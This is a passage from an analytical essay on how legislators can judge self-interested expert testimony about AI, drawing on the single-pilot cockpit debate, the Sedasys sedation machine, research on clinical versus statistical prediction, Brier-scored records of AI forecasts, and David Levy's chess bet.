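- A solo stretch would last two to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet.

In one simulator experiment, almost all the pilots worried about losing the second pilot's checks. We should discount that opinion because their jobs are at stake. But in one scenario the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back. That is evidence for the checks whatever the participants wanted, though two pilots sometimes make the same mistake together. Another result favors the planemakers, since the tests found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed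 when a solo stretch ended early, but that experiment had few participants.

The planemakers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. This doesn't prove that the systems work badly, since they may be unfinished or secret. The study therefore leaves open whether a future cockpit could make solo flying safe. EASA accepted that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in a current cockpit is as safe as two. It now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology in planes that still have two pilots, which would let it test a system for detecting one pilot's incapacitation with the other there as a backup.

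The unions' statements add little to this evidence. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. In *RCO Update*, an article for ALPA, Francis (2025) says that the union will oppose smaller crews "in all forms, in all venues". Since it would object to any design for a smaller crew, we learn almost nothing from its objection to a particular one. ALPA also reports that 190 members of the House and 35 senators signed letters supporting two pilots, but it had sent 175 pilots to lobby them.

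In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign to keep two pilots on every flight. Its unions represent nearly 16.5 million workers, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, but they had already resolved in 2024 to oppose smaller crews. Few of those workers have ever flown a plane, and their agreement is mostly solidarity.

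The regulator's conclusion deserves more weight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, has warned that regulators can end up serving manufacturers, and Francis writes that EASA was supporting the advocates of solo flying. If it was, its finding is stronger evidence for the pilots because it went against the agency's own leaning. But ALPA's president says that "sustained advocacy" stalled the plan, so political pressure may have made the agency more cautious.

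Even a fact that both sides accept may not settle the argument. Walsh (2026) reported in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* that nearly 77% of pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit within the previous four weeks. The survey comes from an interested party, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. If the figure is roughly right, a planemaker can argue that pilots need longer rests during flights, and a union can argue that nobody should leave a tired pilot alone.

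The pilots have the better case on the evidence available in 2026, so a legislator has reason to listen to them even though their union was wrong about the third crew member. Going from three people to two left someone to catch a pilot's mistake or take over if she collapsed. Going from two to one removes that person for hours at a time. The pilots' case could still fail if a machine proves able to catch those mistakes and take over when needed.

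### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Its maker, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, designed it so that a doctor and a nurse could give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, without an anesthesia specialist in the room. The machine tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to respond through a handset. If oxygen or breathing fell too far, it stopped the drug.

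The American Society of Anesthesiologists claimed that a machine could not match the care and diligence of a trained professional, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*. The society's members could have lost fees to the machine. Johnson & Johnson also had a stake in its sales, and the doctors who perform colonoscopies could have used it to offer propofol without calling in another specialist.

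The best evidence came from a trial that the company ran on 1,000 patients in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the results. Half the patients were randomly assigned to Sedasys. The others got the usual treatment, in which a nurse gave older sedatives under the doctor's direction. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of the Sedasys group had a significant drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. Sedasys patients also recovered from sedation in less than half the time. For upper examinations, the main measure of oxygen loss favored Sedasys, but the difference was not statistically significant.

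One result supported the anesthesiologists. Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0%) of the others. Chance could explain a gap that small, but anesthesiologists are trained to handle deep sedation. No Sedasys patient died or had a serious complication. However, if one patient in 500 died or had a serious complication, a group of 496 would include no such case more than a third of the time.

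The trial also didn't test the anesthesiologists' claim, which compared the machine with a professional trained in anesthesia. No such professional gave the sedation in either group of patients. Sedasys could easily be safer than a nurse using older drugs and still be less safe than an anesthesiologist using propofol. A vendor at the tax hearing could make the same kind of comparison by showing that its agent does better than unlicensed preparers.

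In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers voted 8 to 2 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. They wanted better training for users, a follow-up study, and one person whose only job was to monitor the patient. The FDA refused approval and the company appealed, according to The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The agency saw the cases of deep sedation as a reason not to let people without training in general anesthesia give propofol. It also objected that nobody had tested whether the company's proposed training improved results for patients.

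The agency's staff don't earn fees for sedation, so their agreement with the anesthesiologists is stronger evidence than another letter from the society. But regulators have their own bias, because the public blames them more for approving a dangerous device than for delaying a good one.

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, after an independent group had developed a training program. The agency required hospitals to keep an anesthesia provider immediately available, but said further studies might allow it to drop this rule. Only a handful of facilities used the machine, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. In *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, Gapinski quotes the company saying it wanted to concentrate on products with higher growth. A month earlier, the company had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business.

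Sedasys was withdrawn before there was enough experience with it to show whether the anesthesiologists were right about safety. A machine that saves money by replacing a specialist is less attractive if the specialist has to stay nearby, however safe the machine is. Sedasys also worked for only a few routine procedures. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics concluded that it wasn't financially worthwhile for most hospitals, and listed the anesthesiologists' opposition among the causes of its failure. If their opposition helped cause the failure, the failure can't also confirm what they said about the product.

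### Clinical and statistical prediction

The longest of these disputes is about statistical formulas, which are much simpler than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from the same kind of information, such as using a prisoner's age, record and test scores to predict whether he will break parole. In clinical prediction a professional weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional.

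This was partly an admission against interest, because Meehl treated patients himself. But he had also helped develop a personality test that clinicians score by formula, so he also had an interest in formulas doing well.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while professionals did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Formulas also outperformed experienced professionals. Professionals did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which many would have considered their greatest advantage.

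In a 1996 article, Grove and Meehl reviewed professionals' objections to statistical prediction. They suggested that professionals resisted it partly because they feared losing work to technology and partly because they were poorly trained in statistics. They answered each objection anyway, because a clinician who fears losing work can still have a good argument.

One objection is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats an individual. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that someone forced to play Russian roulette only once would still choose the gun with one bullet over the gun with five.

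Other clinicians proposed using both methods. But when the two disagree about whether to release a prisoner, the parole board has to follow one of them. The board could enter the psychologist's opinion into a second formula along with all the other information, but that is still statistical prediction.

Clinicians also said that they notice things no formula includes. Meehl had raised this point himself in 1954. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg, so we should ignore the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that professionals who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions, and overrule more correct predictions than wrong ones. A committee can test the clinicians' objection in any field by recording each time a professional overrules the machine and counting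 how often the professional was right.

Some people thought it was wrong to reduce a patient to a number. Accuracy figures can't refute that objection because it concerns ethics, but Grove and Meehl answered that using a method that makes more mistakes is hardly kinder.

The professionals were wrong about their accuracy, but this doesn't mean a formula could do their jobs. People still had to decide which facts mattered and collect them, and in many studies the formula's inputs included clinicians' own ratings. The studies also tested prediction but not treatment. And a formula can't remove an interested expert's bias from the inputs she supplies, as Murrie and colleagues found with forensic experts.

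No regulator ruled on this dispute, so clinics, courts and parole boards made their own choices. Many professionals kept trusting their own judgment long after the evidence was against it. If the accountants' society claims that its members can predict which returns will be audited better than a formula can, these studies are a good reason to doubt it. They are much weaker evidence on whether an AI agent can work out what a client forgot to mention.

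### Famous cases are a selected sample

Counting cases like these is a poor way to judge how often professions are right about machines, because people tend to retell the disputes that ended in embarrassment, such as Hinton's advice about radiologists. Few people write about a profession that warned against a bad machine which then quietly disappeared, or one that welcomed a good machine without a fight.

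Suppose there have been 100 disputes, and the profession was right in 60 of them. Writers later retell 30% of the cases in which the profession was wrong, because those are entertaining, but only 5% of those in which it was right. That makes 12 famous cases in which the profession was wrong and three in which it was right. A reader who knew only these cases would conclude that professions are wrong 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

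The evidence in this section is also selective. The crew dispute is unusually well documented because it became serious enough to reach the president. Sedasys appears in a government list of failed innovations, which excludes any device that anesthesiologists opposed but hospitals went on to use successfully for decades. The 136 prediction studies also had to interest a researcher and usually an editor, though a collection that large is much harder to distort than three anecdotes.

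The committee's staff can do better by choosing the cases before they know the outcomes. They could list every state bill from the past thirty years that proposed letting software, or a worker without a license, do a licensed professional's job. For each bill that passed, they would record what the profession predicted and then check complaints, penalties and prices over the next five years. Predictions about failed bills are harder to check, but a neighboring state may have passed the same bill. The legislators would learn more about how far to trust the accountants' society from twenty such cases than from a larger number of famous ones.

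## Check the record of forecasts about AI

The staff can also check how well people have predicted AI itself. Researchers have spent several years collecting forecasts of AI progress that include specific dates, and many of those dates have now passed. The forecasters include people whose jobs AI threatens, people who build it, and people with no stake in it, so comparing their mistakes can help show how much self-interest affects forecasts.

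### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

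Suppose the accountant and the product manager had each answered three questions a year before the hearing.

| Question | Accountant | Product manager | Result | Her score | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent pass the licensing exam by June? | 30% | 90% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Will it get 95 of 100 partnership returns right by December? | 5% | 70% | No | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| Will an insurer cover returns that nobody reviewed by December? | 10% | 60% | No | 0.01 | 0.36 |
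| Average | | | | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The accountant was badly wrong about the exam but has the better average score. The product manager would have done better by answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to tell skill from luck. A comparison is also fair only if both people answered the same questions, since anyone can get a good score by picking easy ones.

Forecasters also can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the accountant thinks the agent has a 30% chance of passing, she can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score of 0.27 for saying 5% to please her members.

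### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the average chance each group gave to four AI results that occurred, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

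| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we score these group figures as if each were one person's forecast, the experts get 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. But all four events happened, so this comparison favors the group that expected more progress. Across all questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

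Domain experts seem to expect more technological change than superforecasters do, which helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore come from general optimism about their fields as well as from knowing more about AI.

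The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because they probably all came from language models improving faster than most people expected. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three results between 2.2 and 3.5 times. If the four results were independent tests, we could multiply those ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI, but if they amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between those two, probably nearer the low end.

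Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

A trend is also easy to extend wrongly. Suppose the agent prepared 10% of partnership returns correctly last year and 20% this year. Extending the trend in a straight line gives 30% next year, while doubling again gives 40%. Neither trend can continue past 100%, but scores on AI tests often rise faster than a straight line in the early years.

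From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI test scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters forecast scores that were far too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The AI experts did better in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

A good record on questions like these doesn't settle longer-term disputes. The Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much danger they expected by 2100. A committee can use a forecaster's record of predicting test scores a year ahead to judge her next such prediction, but that record is little help in judging her forecasts for 2050.

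### Biologists' forecasts of a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, which is a large part of a laboratory scientist's skill. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists, according to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

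Generalist forecasters, who don't troubleshoot experiments for a living, expected a similar delay, so biologists' wish to believe that a machine couldn't match them at troubleshooting may not fully explain their forecasts. Some participants may also not have known how good the models were when they answered.

### The laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about doing experiments, which is harder than answering questions about them. In the summer of 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do a series of tasks involved in building a virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models. Nobody taught either group techniques or told them which materials to use.

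Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people would complete the three most important tasks. Here are the actual results and the median forecasts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
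| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, which would explain why they were so far off even for the group without AI. The superforecasters came closest, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

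The trial is stronger evidence that the work was hard than that AI didn't help. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed all three tasks. The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since 77 people would almost never produce just four successes at that rate. But the forecasters also expected the AI group to succeed 2.25 times as often as the other group, and the trial can't rule that out, because its margin of error runs from about a quarter as often to 2.6 times as often (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

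There were also signs of a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made completing the main three about 1.3 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. The virologists' forecasts of 40% and 30% have the same ratio, so they may have judged AI's contribution better than anyone else, even though they badly misjudged how well beginners would do.

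### METR's trial with programmers

Programmers made a similar mistake about their own work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts with the recorded times.

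| Group | Effect of AI on the time needed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists (forecast) | 39% less |
| 54 AI experts (forecast) | 38% less |
| The developers (forecast) | 24% less |
| The developers (estimate afterwards) | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The tasks the developers expected to take longest generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged AI's effect, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, people who used AI became less impressed with it as they went, while those who weren't allowed to use it became more convinced that it would have helped.

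These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and they reported that AI lacked the background knowledge they had picked up. Someone starting a new program might have gained a lot from the same tools. In a note on how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down.

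After finding a slowdown in its first trial, METR started a second in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR (2026) believes the true improvement was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

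By February 2026, METR thought that recent models were materially speeding developers up (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). The developers' original forecast of 24%, though wrong when they made it, may therefore have been about right a year later. A legislator who in late 2026 cites the 19% slowdown is describing the effect of AI models from early 2025.

### Mathematicians and the Riemann hypothesis

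Mathematics produced some of the largest surprises. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, a paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance. That July, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (Willison 2025). The hypothesis, an 1859 claim that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

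Litt did warn in the same passage that the obstacles he listed might disappear soon. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reported that by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. He conceded in August, with more than three years to go. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved a general version of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the night before had asked whether such a proof was still several years away.

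Litt's concession is an admission against interest, since it cost him money and he does mathematics for a living. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he says he had expected AI to do mathematics more as people do, so that it would need all of a mathematician's skills to write a great paper. The models still lack many of those skills, but they can make up for it by being far better than people at others. He adds that the high-quality work they do is a small part of what mathematicians do. An accountant would make the same mistake if she listed everything she needs to prepare a return and assumed that an AI agent needs it too.

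AI researchers did no better than Litt. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, though checking that result could take several years.

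AI's successes should also be compared with the number of attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and said it had solved 63% of them completely. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that it had tried its model on about 4,000. Mathematicians who say "AI can't solve my problem" may still be right in most cases, even in a year when AI has solved the most famous problem.

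### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best continuing record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI did so a little over a year later. The 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, but the same events resolved all three forecasts, so they shouldn't count as three failures.

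The panel forecast a score of 14% on a hard programming test, and a model soon reached 33%. The forecast was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because the test was so short. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven points.

LEAP's forecasters have since become more optimistic about progress. In the spring of 2026 they predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

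LEAP asked superforecasters, experts and the public to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating rose the most, by 0.39 points, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might surpass people within a few years, made many predictions with specific dates. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Company leaders also tended to promise things too soon. But even *AI 2027* underestimated earnings. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning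 at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

### Are test scores underpredicted and benefits overpredicted?

These results suggest that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical benefits. A rule this simple would be convenient for the committee, which could raise every forecast of test scores and lower every forecast of practical benefits. The evidence is in the table.

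| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match top virologists on a written test? | After 2030 | April 2025 |
| What will AI score on a hard programming test in 2026? | 14% | At least 33% |
| How long a software task can AI do, 80% of the time, by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| How many novices will complete the laboratory tasks with AI? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How will AI change experienced developers' time in early 2025? | 24% to 39% less | 19% more |
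| What share of work tasks will people do with AI's help by the end of 2025? | 4% | 5.7% |
| How much will OpenAI and Anthropic earn, at a yearly rate, by the end of 2026? | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The first five rows fit the rule, but the last two, which Todd reports, don't. People used AI at work more than forecasters expected, and paid more for it. They may have gotten little benefit, like the developers who only thought they were working faster. Still, it is hard to explain $100 billion of revenue entirely by customers fooling themselves. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

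Mathematics doesn't fit well either. Proving an open conjecture is what mathematicians do at work, and almost everyone underestimated how soon AI would do it.

Another explanation for the first five rows is that people may overestimate today's AI and underestimate how fast it will improve. The questions about tests were about what future AI would do, while those in the two trials were about how much good the existing tools were doing. Yu and colleagues' chatbot users, who expected to save far more time than they did, were also judging an existing tool. The developers' forecast was too high for early 2025 and perhaps about right a year later, which fits this explanation better than it fits the simple rule.

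Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to guess how an existing model scores on a test they haven't seen, and to predict how much time AI will save accountants in three years. This record includes neither kind of question. If the simple rule is right, people will guess too low on the test and too high on the time saved, and if the other explanation is right, they will do the reverse. Until somebody does this research, a committee should be equally wary of a vendor's estimate of how much his product helps today and a professional's claim that it won't help in 2029.

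### How much can self-interest explain?

If professionals shaped their forecasts to protect their jobs, they would consistently underestimate AI. The biology experts underestimated it on the written test, but the virologists then overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help, an error that makes their own skill look easier to replace. The developers also overestimated AI, even though a tool that cut their hours by a quarter could threaten their pay.

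People without those stakes made the same mistakes. Superforecasters have no career in mathematics or AI research to protect, though they do have a stake in whether AI can replace forecasters. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. The economists had no obvious reason to want the developers to work faster, and they overestimated the gain in speed more than the developers did.

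The developer trial gives a rough idea of the size of each error. The developers' forecast was 43 percentage points from the measured result, and the economists' was 58 points from it. If interest accounts for the whole difference between the groups, it lowered the developers' forecast by 15 points, and both groups shared the other 43 points of error. Interest may account for less than 15 points, because the developers had seen the code and the economists hadn't. A committee that discounted the developers because of their interest and listened to the economists would have ended up with a less accurate forecast.

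The wider record suggests that self-interest may explain why one group's forecast is lower than another's, but it doesn't explain errors that nearly everyone made. Self-interest may be why AI researchers predicted that their own job would be automated long after a surgeon's. But a researcher who wanted to impress investors would hardly have predicted that AI would take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem.

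The discount for interest is still necessary. All these people were answering surveys or taking part in experiments, and some could earn money for accuracy, whereas the accountant at the hearing wants to win a vote. But even after the committee has allowed for her interest, her forecast may still be inaccurate, so it needs a separate correction for the error that people with no stake also make.

### How to correct a group's next forecast

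Some researchers already publish corrections of this kind. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts about American democracy, has found that its experts' past forecasts were too pessimistic. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median forecasts next to versions adjusted for that pessimism.

To do the same, the staff would collect a group's old forecasts and compare the stated chances with what happened. Suppose a panel of accountants gave about a 20% chance to each of 20 things that AI agents might do within a year, and agents did eight of them. The things this panel rated at about 20% would then have happened 40% of the time.

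A record of 20 questions is too short to justify moving the next forecast all the way to 40%. One simple compromise is to count the panel's new forecast as ten past cases, two of which came true. Adding the real record of eight in 20 gives ten in 30, or 33%. If the 20 questions were so closely related that they amount to only five independent tests, the record counts as two in five, and the corrected forecast is four in 15, or 27%. The choice of ten is a judgment, and the staff should make it before they know which side the correction will help.

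Forecasts of dates instead need a correction for the speed of progress. If *AI 2027* put some ability 18 months from now, and progress continued at 65% of the pace it forecast, the ability would arrive in about 28 months. At 75%, it would take 24. The staff's answer would have moved by four months because two people updated an estimate between February and July.

That is a mild example of the main danger, which is that forecasters and AI both change faster than the record grows. Steinhardt's AI researchers had already improved by the second year of his contest, so a correction based on the first year would have made their forecasts too high. LEAP's superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts do. If the staff moved the superforecasters' date even earlier because superforecasters expected progress to be too slow in 2022, they would be correcting an error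 that the superforecasters may already have fixed.

Relying on a record from the wrong kind of question is just as risky. If the staff had concluded from the tournament that experts underestimate AI, and had doubled the laboratory forecast of 27%, they would have predicted 54%, when the actual result was 5%. Forecasters can also overcorrect after a single surprise. After learning the laboratory results, they predicted that only 7% of novices would succeed with the AI models of 2026, and 11% with those of 2030. Those figures depend heavily on nine people who finished in the summer of 2025.

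The staff can guard against this by testing the correction before using it. They could calculate it from a group's forecasts for 2025, apply it to the same group's forecasts for 2026, and compare the Brier scores of the corrected and raw forecasts. If the corrected forecasts score no better, the staff should drop the correction and give the committee the raw forecast, the group's past errors, and a simple extension of the trend.

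## Ask questions that reward accuracy

A correction like this needs scored forecasts, and most testimony contains nothing that can be scored. A lawyer who tells a legislature that "AI will never replace a good lawyer" can't be proved wrong. Her claim has no deadline, and if software takes over her colleagues' work, she can reply that they weren't good lawyers.

To turn her opinion into a forecast, the staff have to settle a task, a standard, a date and a judge. Her sentence contains at least three questions:

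1. By December 31, 2027, will an AI agent on public sale find at least as many clauses that could cost a tenant money as the median of five lawyers with ten years' experience? The staff draw fifty commercial leases at random, and three retired judges mark the lists without knowing who wrote them.
2. By July 1, 2028, will this state let a company sell AI legal advice that no licensed lawyer has reviewed? The legislature's own lawyers check the statutes and court rules.
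3. Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics count at least 10% fewer lawyers in May 2029 than in May 2026? The staff look up the published figures.

If she answers 70%, 15% and 10%, the committee learns that she mostly doubts the regulators and the market, not the software.

The staff should look for loopholes in the wording before anyone answers. An agent that finds every costly clause but also flags forty harmless ones would pass the first question as written, so the question needs a penalty for false alarms. The answer format can also change people's estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw the odds of other rare events as examples.

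### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the lawyer privately gives the first question a 30% chance, and the staff score her by the plain distance between her forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.42 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). If she says 0%, it is 0.30, so this rule rewards her for faking certainty.

The Brier score squares the distance between a forecast and the outcome, which removes the incentive to misstate a belief. Any misstatement adds its square to the forecaster's expected score, and lower scores are better. If she believes an event has a 30% chance but says 0%, she adds 0.3², or 0.09. A rule under which forecasters expect their best score from saying what they believe is called a *proper scoring rule*.

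A proper scoring rule works only if the forecaster cares more about her score than about the effect of her answer. Suppose the state pays each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score. An accountant who believes the probability is 30% but reports 0% gives up $90 on average. But the tax bill would cost her $40,000 a year, so if her exaggeration makes it one percentage point less likely to pass, she gains an expected $400 in the first year alone.

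A bigger prize helps less than one might expect, because small distortions barely reduce the expert's expected winnings. With $10,000 at stake, she would still do best to understate her belief by about 7 points if the effect on the vote is proportional to the distortion. Giving the whole prize to the top scorer would make things worse. With few questions and a hundred rivals, someone who honestly answers 30% would seldom win, so entrants would gamble on 0% or 100%.

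The staff could more easily weaken the link between an expert's answer and her income by collecting forecasts before anyone drafts a bill and publishing only the group's median until the questions are settled. Confidentiality would also protect her from her professional society, though she could still slant her answer to sway the committee.

### David Levy's chess bet

Some forecasters bet their own money on their predictions. In August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

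Levy was earning £895 a year, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). They shook hands and wrote nothing down. Seymour Papert of MIT later joined for £250. Papert wanted to bet on five years, but Levy said that would be unfair to him. The programmer Ed Kozdrowicki also put in £250, and around 1974 Michie raised his own share, which brought the total to £1,250.

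Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. The program could search only a few moves ahead, so Levy made quiet moves whose purpose would appear much later. He nearly lost the first game, and lost the fourth after choosing a risky opening to see what would happen, but he won the match 3½–1½. Three of the people who had bet against him paid promptly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints a letter in which Levy says Kozdrowicki never paid.

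Levy won a second bet, for $1,000, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He and *Omni* magazine then offered $5,000 to the makers of the first program to beat him in a match. In December 1989, Deep Thought beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

McCarthy was right that it would happen, but it took 21 years instead of ten. Levy was right about 1978, but in 1973 he also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who trusted Levy's long-range views because he won the bet would have been misled.

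The terms also left out some of what McCarthy cared about. He wrote to Levy that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an *intelligent* program to win, and the progress had come from programs that searched huge numbers of positions by brute force. Levy had more at stake than the £1,250. He told the Computer History Museum that the publicity was "very good for my career", which by 1978 included advising Texas Instruments on a chess program.

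### Daniel Litt's bet on mathematics

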